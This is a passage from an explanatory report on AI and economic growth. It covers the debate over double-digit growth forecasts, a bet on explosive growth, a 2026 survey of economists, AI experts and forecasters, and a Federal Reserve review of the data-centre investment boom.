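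Moll and Imas suggest a baseline of 4 to 5% growth instead of double digits, though they say they are not making a forecast. This is far above what most economists expect. In a 2026 article translated by 虎嗅网, Charles Jones says growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually automates nearly every weak link, but he is writing about a period of decades. The economist Gad Levanon expects 3 to 4% growth through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

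### How quickly automation spreads

The same technology can produce very different growth rates depending on how long firms take to adopt it. The table shows how much a given rise in output adds to annual growth if the increase is spread evenly over the period.

| Total rise in output | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
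| Twofold | 14.9% | 7.2% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| Tenfold | 58% | 26% | 12% | 5.9% |

Even a technology that made the economy ten times as productive would raise output by less than 10% a year on average if its full effect took more than about 24 years to arrive.

Electricity took longer than that. Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899, and took about two more decades to reach half. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after the power station opened.

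Computers took less time to raise productivity, though the length of the delay depends on the starting date. Intel began selling microprocessors in 1971, and IBM launched its personal computer in 1981. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Their contribution appeared in the mid-1990s, according to 虎嗅网, about 24 years after the microprocessor and 14 after the IBM machine. The same delays after the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put AI's productivity gains in 2046 or 2036.

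AI researcher Mohammad Bavarian predicted in 2022 that American growth could rise above 20% within ten years. Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) answers that electricity, consumer goods and rapid travel created a different world in the fifty years after 1870, but measured growth in those years does not seem to have been extreme.

There are good reasons to expect a shorter delay with AI than with electricity, at least for office work. AI runs on computers and internet connections that companies already have, and a developer can give millions of users a better model on the same day. Workers can give it instructions in ordinary language. AI can also write much of the software that connects it to a company's records, so it may speed up its own adoption. These advantages help less with physical work, because someone has to build and install each robot.

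Moll and Imas also warn against thinking of AI as a million new workers. Companies know how to employ people, who can attend meetings, walk over to the warehouse and take responsibility for mistakes. An AI system with the same professional knowledge may need new permissions, better records and someone to answer for its decisions. If companies solve these problems once and copy the solution, adoption could still speed up suddenly.

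### Work people want done by people

If the output of what AI makes grows by 30% a year and all other output grows by 1%, total growth reaches 10% only while AI's output receives at least 31% of spending. Weak links tend to reduce that share as automated goods become cheap.

Moll and Imas expect a large part of spending to keep going to messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods". On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas defines relational goods and services as those whose value depends partly on human involvement. For example, people might pay to watch a ballerina even if a robot could perform the same steps. Human time remains scarce however many robots there are, so these services could become more expensive relative to everything else.

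Patel doubts that such services could be a large part of an economy in which machines build factories and do research. They might well be tiny by volume, but GDP counts goods and services at their prices, and a concert could cost more than a car if cars became cheap enough.

A better reason for doubt is that investment can keep GDP growing quickly whatever consumers prefer, if the owners of automated factories spend most of their income on more factories. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, focuses on this kind of investment. It uses government records of what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast physical capital could reproduce itself once machines do all the work. The result is a ceiling on growth, because the calculation doesn't show that anyone would want to keep investing at the highest possible rate.

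An Oxford academic argues in The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* that AI will do little for productivity in care, construction, hospitality and personal services. The academic estimates that manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20%. Over ten years, that gain would add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, bringing American growth to almost 4%. The academic calls Amodei's prediction an illusion, but the growth rate in this example is close to Moll and Imas's baseline.

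Noahpinion's *Roundup #80* suggests that people in rich countries may be running out of things they want, which could also limit growth. The very rich show little sign of this. But many people might use higher productivity to work less. They would be better off, and GDP would grow more slowly.

### Customers and investment

An economy can have the machines to produce much more and still lack enough buyers. When AI replaces a worker, the income from the job goes to whoever owns the AI, and rich owners usually save a larger share of their income than workers do. Unless those savings fund new investment, companies will sell less than they can produce and have less reason to expand.

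The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues shows how large the shift could be. The economy produces $132 for every $100 it would have produced without AI, and workers receive about $60 either way. Suppose workers spend 90% of their income and owners of capital spend 50%. Consumption then falls from 74% of output to 68%, so investment has to rise from 26% to 32% for everything produced to be sold. That would be a high rate for a rich country, although companies building data centres and power stations might want to invest that much.

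The Korea Times essay notes that investment rates are stagnant or falling in the United States and Britain, and almost twice as high in many emerging economies. Such high rates are possible, but those economies took many years to reach them. Governments could support spending by taxing capital income and giving money to displaced workers, and central banks could cut interest rates.

A complete collapse in demand is less likely than a shortfall, for reasons Patel discusses with Imas and Trammell. But a shortfall could still keep growth below 10% in an economy that would otherwise have barely reached that rate.

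### Losses from cyberattacks

AI can make attacks cheaper and more frequent, and an automated economy has more systems to attack. According to EconoTimes' *Cyber attacks?* (2026), Amodei himself warns in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* about people using AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

Attacks would have to cause enormous direct losses to prevent double-digit growth. Reducing one year's growth from 15% to 10% would require losing about 4% of that year's output, equivalent to stopping the entire economy for 16 days. Growth would then be faster the following year as production recovered. Stolen money and damaged equipment don't directly reduce GDP, because GDP measures production rather than wealth.

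Fear of attacks could slow growth more than the attacks themselves. A bank that can't be sure its AI agents are secure may keep people in charge of payments, and a government may delay automating the power grid after a serious incident elsewhere. Such decisions would weaken the first assumption, fast automation, even if no single attack caused large losses.

### Automated research

Recent evidence on research is more favourable to the insiders. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing AI research probably explains most of this, and METR found no bottleneck that would prevent the acceleration from continuing.

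This evidence covers one kind of research at one company. The gains might not carry over to sciences that depend on laboratories and clinical trials.

The models may also overstate the importance of research. Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, says on the podcast Epoch After Hours that people thinking about explosive growth have relied too heavily on one kind of model, in which only a lack of research holds technology back. If something else also holds it back, a large increase in AI researchers could advance technology less than that model predicts.

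### What GDP leaves out

Moll and Imas acknowledge that GDP may miss some of AI's benefits. Suppose a family would have paid a lawyer $500 for a will, but gets an equally good one from a free chatbot and spends the $500 on a holiday. The family spends the same amount but now has both a will and a holiday. GDP generally leaves out free services, so it doesn't record the gain.

The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) argues that GDP overstates AI's immediate contribution by counting huge spending on data centres, and understates its wider effect on productivity. Companies often record the cost of training models and preparing data as a running expense, although both are investments in future production.

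Adjusting for quality can greatly change estimates of AI's contribution to growth. Economists from the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada estimate that the American AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025, or about 0.8% of the economy, and that its quality-adjusted output was growing by 2,600% a year, according to the newsletter Import AI. If all that output went directly to final buyers, growth that fast would add more than 20 percentage points to GDP growth at the earlier year's prices, but less than one point at the later year's much lower prices. Companies actually buy much of it to make other products, so GDP doesn't count it separately.

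Trammell, in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, thinks GDP has a more basic problem than missing services. It measures prosperity well if everyone has the same tastes and people keep dividing their budgets in the same way as they get richer, but these conditions don't hold. Countries with high GDP are still usually better places to live, but GDP is a much less reliable way to compare two possible futures with different technologies. Trammell argues that people should often hope for the future with slower GDP growth. Moll and Imas could therefore be right about GDP even if AI changed people's lives far more than 4 to 5% growth suggests.

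### Why the insiders expect more

Moll and Imas mainly blame extrapolation for the double-digit predictions. People at AI companies see their own work speed up and may expect the same elsewhere, although writing software is one of the tasks AI does best. Moll and Imas also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant growth models.

Motivated reasoning is hard to prove, and an employer's interests don't reliably predict someone's views. Imas, for example, is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind but rejects forecasts of double-digit growth. According to 虎嗅网, Charles Jones, whose models suggest slow gains, took leave from Stanford to become a paid Anthropic employee in June 2026, after finishing his article.

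Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups start from different beliefs about how the world changes, and that these may matter more than their beliefs about AI. Moll and Imas are a good example, since they agree with the insiders about AI's abilities but expect much slower growth.

### The terms of the bet

On 15 and 16 August 2026, Moll and his opponents agreed on their bet in an exchange on X. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if, by the end of 2033, real US GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a single year, measured from its earlier peak. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on that side, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. On the other side, Moll staked $40,000 and Andrew Ho staked $200,000.

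The bet appears to have grown since. In a November roundup, which EconoTimes summarises, the economist Arnold Kling writes that Moll is risking $80,000 to win $20,000. He also lists Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson on Moll's.

At odds of four to one, a bet on fast growth breaks even if fast growth has a 20% chance. MacAskill and his partners could therefore think they will probably lose and still consider the bet worth making. They may also want a chance somewhat above 20%, because winning $4 would mean less to them in a world where everyone was suddenly much richer. The Marginal Revolution post on the bet sides with Moll but describes both sides as sincere.

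The 15% threshold is so high that Moll could win even if Amodei were right. Growth of 12% a year from 2030 would fit Amodei's prediction but stay below the threshold every year. Even the 15.4% growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario would be almost exactly 15% per person if the population grew as slowly as the labour force does in that model. Moll could also win if growth reached 8%, even though his and Imas's baseline would then be much too low. The bet ends in 2033, so a win for Moll wouldn't rule out an explosion later in the essay's 10-to-15-year period.

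A win for the other side would be much more informative, though it wouldn't prove that explosive growth would last. US GDP rose by more than 17% in both 1941 and 1942, when war production put idle workers and factories to use. A year of 15% growth in peacetime would be very hard to explain without AI, but the burst could still end once companies had automated the easiest work.

An earlier bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders allows more time and relies less on GDP. According to *Explosive Growth Bet*, a post on the blog Bet On It, Barnett wins if, by 2043, either world output or world energy consumption exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30% in a single year. The energy condition could detect a rapid expansion of factories and data centres that GDP measured poorly, although it would miss growth from more efficient energy use. The blog's author, the economist Bryan Caplan,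 expects to lose a separate bet with Barnett about AI's abilities, but is still willing to bet against him on growth.

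## The 2026 survey of economists, AI experts and forecasters

Bets and published models come from a few people who already have a strong interest in the question. To find out what a wider group expects, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI experts were 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers from think tanks. Superforecasters are people who have been exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly about world politics.

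The survey took about eight hours on average, giving respondents much more time to think than an ordinary poll does. The organisers paid experts $100 an hour and superforecasters $60, and offered prizes for the most insightful written explanations. They also asked anyone who gave contradictory answers to reconsider. They did not reward accuracy, which would be hard to do for a forecast about 2050.

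### Three versions of 2030

Respondents first gave overall forecasts, then forecasts for each of three scenarios of AI progress. They also estimated how likely each scenario was to best describe AI at the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | AI shortens years of research to months or days |
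| Software | AI does half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | AI does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | AI outperforms every freelance engineer |
| Physical work | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes | Robots do the dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis drive anywhere people can | Robots can help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average odds | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
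| AI experts' average odds | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters' average odds | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public's average odds | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

AI counts as having an ability only if it can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios don't specify how widely companies use AI, so respondents had to judge that for themselves.

Economists and AI experts gave almost the same average odds, but people within each group differed widely. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario a 17% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

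### Growth with and without rapid progress

The table shows median forecasts of average annual GDP growth over two five-year periods. For the rapid scenario, the brackets show the range that the typical respondent thought had an 80% chance of containing the true figure.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–29, overall view | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
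| 2025–29, rapid progress | 3.3% (1.2–5.5%) | 3.7% (2.2–6.5%) | 3.7% (2.0–6.0%) | 3.5% (2.0–6.0%) |
| 2045–49, overall view | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 2045–49, rapid progress | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

The study's headline figure of around 4% growth by 2050 is the median for economists and AI experts together.

For 2025–29, economists expect growth of 2.0% if AI progress is slow, 2.6% if it is moderate and 3.3% if it is rapid. Weighting these forecasts by the average odds economists give each scenario produces 2.5%, close to their overall forecast. Even becoming certain of rapid progress would change the typical economist's forecast only modestly, raising expected growth in the late 2040s from 2.5% to 3.5%.

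Karger and colleagues calculate that this extra growth would still make the American economy 25% larger in 2050, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. They also point out that growth per person could exceed that of the post-war boom, because the population is now growing more slowly.

The productivity forecasts are higher than most of the estimates based on Acemoglu's formula. For the late 2040s, economists expect TFP to grow by 2.5% a year if AI progress is rapid and by 1.1% if it is slow. The difference of 1.4 percentage points is about twice Aghion and Bunel's central estimate of AI's effect and 20 times Acemoglu's. Economists therefore expect very capable AI to raise productivity growth by much more than Acemoglu estimates, but they expect nothing close to explosive growth.

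AI experts disagree much more among themselves. If progress is rapid, a quarter of them expect growth of 10% or more in the late 2040s, which is close to Dario Amodei's prediction, and another quarter expect about 3% or less, which is below the median economist's forecast.

### Jobs, wealth and policy

Overall, the median economist expects the labour force participation rate, which is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62.6% at the start of 2025 to 58.3% by 2050. If AI progress is rapid, the median forecast for 2050 is 55.0%, with a range of 45.5 to 61.0%.

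Karger and colleagues attribute around 10 million lost jobs to AI in the rapid scenario. Economists expect labour force participation to fall by 7 points in that scenario, from 62% in early 2026 to 55%, and by 2.8 points if progress is slow. Karger and colleagues apply the 4.2-point difference to about 270 million adults, which gives 11 million people, and round down. This assumes that AI has no effect on participation in the slow scenario. But economists expect a rate of 59.2% in that scenario, about three points below the Congressional Budget Office's projection for 2050, so they either expect some effect from AI even there or disagree with the agency about ageing and other trends.

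Their forecasts for unemployment are much milder. If AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects 6% unemployment in 2050 and the median AI expert expects 8%. Unemployment reaches 11.9% in Anthropic's extreme scenario, but that figure is hard to compare with the survey forecasts because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed.

Economists also differ from Anthropic's model on which jobs are at risk. In the survey's rapid-progress scenario, they expect skilled trades and industrial jobs to fall from about 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050, while business and analytical jobs stay at around 20%. In Anthropic's model, electricians and builders fare better than office workers, probably because the model leaves out robots, which can do most physical tasks in the survey's scenario.

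The richest 10% of American households owned 71.2% of the country's wealth in 2023. Economists expect 75% by 2050, or 80% with rapid AI progress, which would be the highest share since 1939. Superforecasters expect 75% even with rapid progress. Economists' median forecast is that the typical household's yearly income, adjusted for inflation, will rise from $80,610 in 2023 to about $93,000 in 2050, or $100,000 with rapid progress.

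Economists and the public differ more over policy than over the forecasts. Most economists support retraining for displaced workers (72%) and more generous unemployment insurance (62%). Only 14% support a government job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public, and 37% support a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, compared with 48% of the public. Economists don't expect any of these policies to change growth much. The largest effect they forecast for 2030 is from a federal programme that spends 0.4% of GDP a year on AI research and infrastructure. They expect it to add 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, or 0.3 if AI progress is rapid.

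### Why so little extra growth?

Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption to explain their forecasts. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. The median economist expects people to use generative AI in about 10% of working hours in 2030 and 40% in 2050. If progress is rapid, with AI surpassing people at most tasks by 2030, the figures are 24% and 62%.

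This measure may understate how fast AI is being adopted. If AI did a whole job, nobody would be working those hours, so they would drop out of the calculation.

Economists also mentioned trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and lower immigration. These could keep growth low, but most of them would do so in the slow scenario too, so they can't explain why growth in the late 2040s is only 1.5 percentage points higher in the rapid scenario.

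Others pointed to the time it takes to build power stations, data centres and robot factories, which led one economist to expect little change by 2030. But delays in adoption and construction justify a low forecast for 2030 much better than one for the late 2040s. By then, companies would have had at least 15 years to build what they needed and reorganise around AI.

Some economists worried that very capable AI could cause social unrest, war or human extinction. A small chance of disaster would greatly lower an average of all possible outcomes, but it should hardly affect the median figures here, because each respondent gave a central estimate that growth was equally likely to exceed or fall below.

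The 20% of respondents with the highest overall growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect AI to bring major scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles. Some of them doubted that American GDP would still mean much in such a changed world, and asked, for example, whether it would include an economy that had expanded into space.

### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

Two economists can give different growth forecasts because they disagree about how soon capable AI will arrive or about what it will do to the economy. Karger and colleagues separate these two sources of disagreement with a variance decomposition. Variance measures how spread out possible outcomes are. It is the average squared distance from the mean, so an outcome two points away counts four times as much as one that is one point away.

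Suppose Ana and Ben both expect 2% growth unless AI progress is rapid. If it is rapid, Ana expects 3% and Ben expects 5%. Ana gives rapid progress a 10% chance and Ben gives it 30%. Each also thinks that, in either scenario, actual growth will typically be about one point away from their forecast. If their views count equally, the variance has four parts:

1. *Uncertainty about growth within a scenario.* A typical miss of one point contributes 1² = 1.00.
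2. *Disagreement about AI's effects.* Ana and Ben agree about growth without rapid progress. With it, their forecasts are two points apart, and Ben's gets three times the weight because he thinks the scenario is three times as likely. The variance between them is 0.25 × 0.75 × 2² = 0.75. Rapid progress has an average probability of 20%, so this contributes 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15.
3. *Uncertainty about which scenario will happen.* Their weighted average forecast is 4.5% with rapid progress and 2% without it. The squared gap is 2.5² = 6.25. Ana's uncertainty about the scenario is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and Ben's is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which average 0.15. This part contributes 0.15 × 6.25 = 0.94.
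4. *Disagreement about the odds.* Ana and Ben are each 10 percentage points from their average of 20%. This contributes 0.1² × 6.25 = 0.06.

The total is 2.15. Only the second and fourth parts measure disagreement, and in this example Ana and Ben disagree more about AI's effects than about its timing. The table compares their shares with those of the economists in the survey, whose figures combine the slow and moderate scenarios.

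| Part of the variance | Ana and Ben | Economists: growth in 2030 | Economists: growth in 2050 | Economists: participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within a scenario | 46.5% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about AI's effects | 7.0% | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario | 43.6% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the odds | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

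For growth in 2030, disagreement about AI's effects is roughly 50 times as large as disagreement about the odds of rapid progress. The other groups show the same pattern. Among AI experts, disagreement about AI's effects accounts for 62% of the variance in forecasts of participation in 2050, while disagreement about the odds of rapid progress accounts for less than 1%.

For economists, though, the largest part of the variance comes from their own uncertainty. In Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen calls the study the best set of estimates for some time and highlights that only about 5% of the variance lies between scenarios. Learning how fast AI had progressed would therefore leave most of the uncertainty about growth in place. If progress turned out to be rapid, economists would become less certain. The standard deviation,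 a measure of the typical forecast error, would rise from 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points for growth in 2030.

The 0.3% depends heavily on the gap between the scenarios because, as the fourth step shows, the effect of disagreement about the odds is proportional to the square of that gap. The published shares imply that economists' average growth forecasts with and without rapid progress were only about one percentage point apart. With so small a gap, even large differences over AI's timing could hardly affect the result. If the gap were about seven points and nothing else changed, the two kinds of disagreement would matter equally.

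The result therefore stems partly from economists' belief that rapid AI progress would add little to growth. Because that belief is about economics, it supports Karger and colleagues' conclusion for the people they surveyed. But for someone who expects capable AI to bring 15% growth, when it arrives would matter a great deal.

Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about timing, because economists differ most over the odds of slow progress. The effect is small because their 2030 growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. A rough correction would move about 2% of the variance from the second part to the fourth.

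### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, Tom Cunningham (2025) listed published forecasts and reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that they differ mainly over how fast AI's abilities will grow, and much less over its current economic impact, how fast it will be adopted or how well its services can replace people's. He also observed that most academic forecasts, including those of Acemoglu and of Aghion and Bunel, assume no growth in AI's abilities.

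His explanation fits the largest gap on the list well. Only two of the fourteen forecasts put AI's boost to annual growth above 10 percentage points, and both assume that AI will eventually do every task. One is the default run of Epoch AI's GATE model. The other, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, has growth rising roughly tenfold to about 18% a year if full automation takes 20 years. The other twelve forecasts put the boost between 0.07 and 2.8 points.

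The explanation is weaker within those twelve, where the highest forecast is still 40 times the lowest. The highest comes from a 2023 essay by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek. They assume that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive, close to Acemoglu's labour saving of 27%. But they apply the gain to all cognitive work, about 60% of the economy, while Acemoglu applies his to 4.6% of tasks. This raises their forecast of output by 18% over ten years. They also add one percentage point a year for faster innovation, which he leaves out. So the forecasts differ mostly over how much of the economy will use AI and whether it will speed up research, rather than how much it helps a worker who uses it.

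Assumptions about AI can also be hard to separate from assumptions about the economy. Korinek and colleagues get growth rates from 2.4% to 15.4% with a single economic model by changing what AI can do, how much people use it and how much it replaces them. Only the first of these is purely about the technology. Anton Shenk, in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026), traces the range of forecasts to three assumptions. The first, which jobs AI can automate, also depends on both the technology and the job.

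The survey is a more direct test because economists had to assume the capable AI that Cunningham thinks they doubt. If doubt about AI were their main reason for low forecasts, those forecasts should have risen close to Amodei's 10 to 15%, but the median rose by only one percentage point, to 3.5%. Similarly, economists who gave the rapid scenario above-average odds had only slightly higher overall growth forecasts than the rest. In a separate panel in February 2026, the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance instead of 10%, yet had the same overall forecast of 2.5% growth for 2030.

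So doubts about AI don't explain why most economists reject double-digit growth, at least for AI as capable as in the rapid scenario. Such doubts may explain more of the gap for AI that can do everything, which the survey didn't ask about. Moll and Imas are another counterexample to Cunningham's view, because they agree with AI insiders about the technology but not about growth.

### Who answered, and what the questions missed

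Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. Of those, 121 met the criteria for inclusion. By contrast, 38 of the 54 superforecasters they invited took part. They had hoped to recruit about 50 well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, but only two of the final 69 economists came from that group.

The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more European than the pool they came from. Only 35% worked in North America, compared with 55% of the pool. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to the underrepresented groups, and this barely changed the growth results. But weighting can't correct for less visible differences. Economists willing to spend eight hours on questions about AI may be unusually interested in it, and nobody knows how the other 97% would have answered.

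The survey also displayed historical data prominently beside the questions, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge could have kept forecasts too close to past experience. An economist who has just seen decades of growth between 0 and 5% may hesitate to enter 12%, even for a world unlike any in the data. The researchers could have measured this effect by hiding the data from a random half of respondents.

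The pooled analysis also treats growth forecasts above 10% as 10%, which limits the influence of very high forecasts, including those of some AI experts who expect much faster growth. This cap doesn't change the medians in the growth table, but it does affect the variance decomposition. The direction of that effect is hard to predict because the cap could reduce both disagreement about AI's effects and the gap between scenarios.

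The survey could have missed respondents' belief in a small chance of explosive growth. Respondents gave only a low, a central and a high figure, with a 10% chance that growth would exceed the high one. Someone who saw a 5% chance of 30% growth could have given the same three answers as someone who thought it impossible. The symmetrical bell curves that Karger and colleagues fitted to the growth answers would not show the difference.

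AI in the rapid scenario surpasses people at most tasks, but not all. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the remaining tasks can slow growth for decades, and Erdil and Besiroglu expect 30% growth only from AI that can do most or all work. The median forecast of 3.5% is therefore not a direct test of the argument for explosive growth. It is still relevant because the scenario describes AI in 2030 and the forecast is for 15 to 20 years later. Respondents who took the scenario seriously had to consider how much further AI would improve by then.

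Karger and colleagues asked about growth in 2025–29 and 2045–49 but not in the 15 years between. To estimate the size of the economy in 2050, they assumed that growth would move steadily from the first rate to the second. An economist who expected AI to bring 8% growth through the 2030s, followed by a return to 3% once companies had adopted it, would have reported the 3% but not the 8%. The survey could therefore have missed the temporary boom that a one-time rise in productivity would produce.

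## The Federal Reserve staff review and other evidence of AI's effects so far

By late 2026, four years after the release of ChatGPT, economists could measure some of AI's effects on the American economy. Carollo, Crane and two colleagues at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, review the evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), which gives their own views rather than the Fed's. They find a huge rise in investment, higher prices for some products, and effects on jobs and productivity that are still small. They did most of the analysis in June 2026 and published it in November.

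### The data-centre boom

Companies planned more than $1 trillion of new data-centre investment in 2025, up from almost $300 billion in 2024, according to a summary of the review, JRJ's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026). In their middle scenario, Carollo and colleagues expect spending to pass $880 billion a year, or over 2% of GDP, by the end of 2027. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Furman puts spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment at about $840 billion a year already. Only about half of that is new, since companies also bought computers before the boom. He estimates that spending is 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend.

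The boom could get much bigger. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) says data centres could require investment of 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032. But some of the gas turbines that power them now take more than five years to arrive, up from two, and some local governments have restricted new projects. Such delays are a problem for the explosive-growth models, in which computing power has to grow very quickly.

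So far, AI has raised some prices without noticeably lowering others. Prices for a group of consumer products that includes computers, televisions and software rose by almost 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3% a year over the previous three years. Memory chips became more expensive because data centres need so many of them, and software companies may be charging for new AI features. The effect on overall inflation is noticeable but limited. WOKV's *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* reports that several Federal Reserve policymakers are worried about it. Higher productivity at companies could eventually bring prices down, but Carollo and colleagues can't yet see that happening.

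### Why estimates of AI's share of growth ran from 92% to zero

Economists disagreed widely about how much this investment added to American growth in 2025, mainly because much of the equipment comes from abroad. GDP counts only domestic production, so statisticians add up all spending, including investment, and then subtract imports. In an example from The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*, a shop that buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000 adds about $500 to American GDP.

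Suppose an economy grows from $1,000 to $1,020 in a year. Companies spend $16 more on data centres than the year before, and $12 of that goes on imported chips and computers. Subtracting the imports leaves $4, so AI investment directly accounts for 20% of the $20 of growth. Without the subtraction, its share would appear to be 80%. If all $16 had gone on imports, the direct contribution would have been zero.

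The table compares several published estimates. They include Furman's early one, reported in Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)*, and one from the consultancy Capital Economics, reported in CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. The American economy grew by 2.2% in 2025.

| Source | Period | AI's contribution | Main reason for the difference |
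|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | first half of 2025 | about 90% of growth | does not subtract imports |
| Hannah Rubinton, St. Louis Fed | first nine months of 2025 | 39% of growth | includes software, computers and research unrelated to AI |
| Capital Economics | 2025 | 0.3 points, or 14% of growth | method not stated |
| Joseph Politano, economic analyst | 2025 | 0.2 points, or 9% of growth | subtracts imports |
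| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | "basically zero" | subtracts imports |

Rubinton regards her 39% as probably the maximum. The lower figures better measure how much AI investment raised American output. But even these depend on rough choices, because the national accounts have no separate line for AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, add up software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. They have to include some ordinary office computers and power lines, and their net figure varies a lot from quarter to quarter.

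Furman has since used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the boom's effect on GDP. Assuming that 75% of the extra equipment and construction is imported, he estimates that the boom raised GDP by only about 0.3% in total between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2026, or less than 0.15 percentage points a year. Carollo and colleagues put the import share at about half. With that share, the direct effect of spending 1.3% of GDP would be 0.65% instead of 0.33%, which is still small compared with the size of the boom.

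Rising share prices add about the same amount, because people who own shares feel richer and spend more. In Furman's simulation, the two effects together raise GDP by 0.6% and lower unemployment by 0.3 percentage points. They also push up interest rates, which discourages other investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, although Furman's figures don't show how much of the fall AI caused.

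The opposite mistake is to treat imports as a loss. The accounts subtract imported AI equipment only to cancel what they have already added as investment or inventories. If companies had not bought the equipment, both entries would disappear and GDP would be roughly the same. The Russian newspaper Kommersant makes this mistake in its report on the third quarter of 2026, when American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3%. It cites a calculation that imports of AI equipment took 1.5 percentage points off growth, and concludes that AI investment is holding the economy back.

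The small contribution also limits the damage if the boom ends. According to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026), Neil Shearing of Capital Economics estimates that a pullback would reduce U.S. growth by about 0.3 percentage points. He expects Taiwan and South Korea, which supply much of the equipment, to suffer more. In Furman's model, the loss is about half a point in the first year if the AI share-price gains also disappear.

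None of these figures measures whether AI makes anyone more productive, since building data centres could give a country's economy the same boost even if nobody ever used them.

### Many users, but little use

Estimates of AI adoption among American firms vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a Census Bureau estimate that about 18% of firms were using AI at the end of 2025. Other surveys that Carollo and colleagues cite put the share at 58 to 78%. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports a share of 69% from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries.

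The wording of the questions and the way researchers count firms each explain some of the gap. Suppose a town has 18 firms with five employees each and two with 200 each, and only the two large firms use AI. Then 10% of firms use AI, but those firms employ 82% of the workers. Large firms do adopt AI more often, so a survey that gives them more weight will report a higher adoption rate.

About 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in late 2025, but only around 10% use it every day. Firms tend to use it in a few departments, such as marketing, IT and finance. Carollo and colleagues find relatively little use in research and development, which matters for forecasts that depend on faster innovation. AI companies are an obvious exception, and Davidson and his co-authors' feedback loop would start there.

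This limited use could explain why AI has hardly affected national productivity. In the 2023 study that Acemoglu used, AI made customer-support agents 14% more productive. If the 10% of workers who use AI every day gained that much on all their work, national productivity would rise by 1.4%. If AI helped with only a quarter of their work, the gain would be 0.35%, or about 0.1 percentage points a year over three years. Occasional users would add something, but the total could easily be too small to detect.

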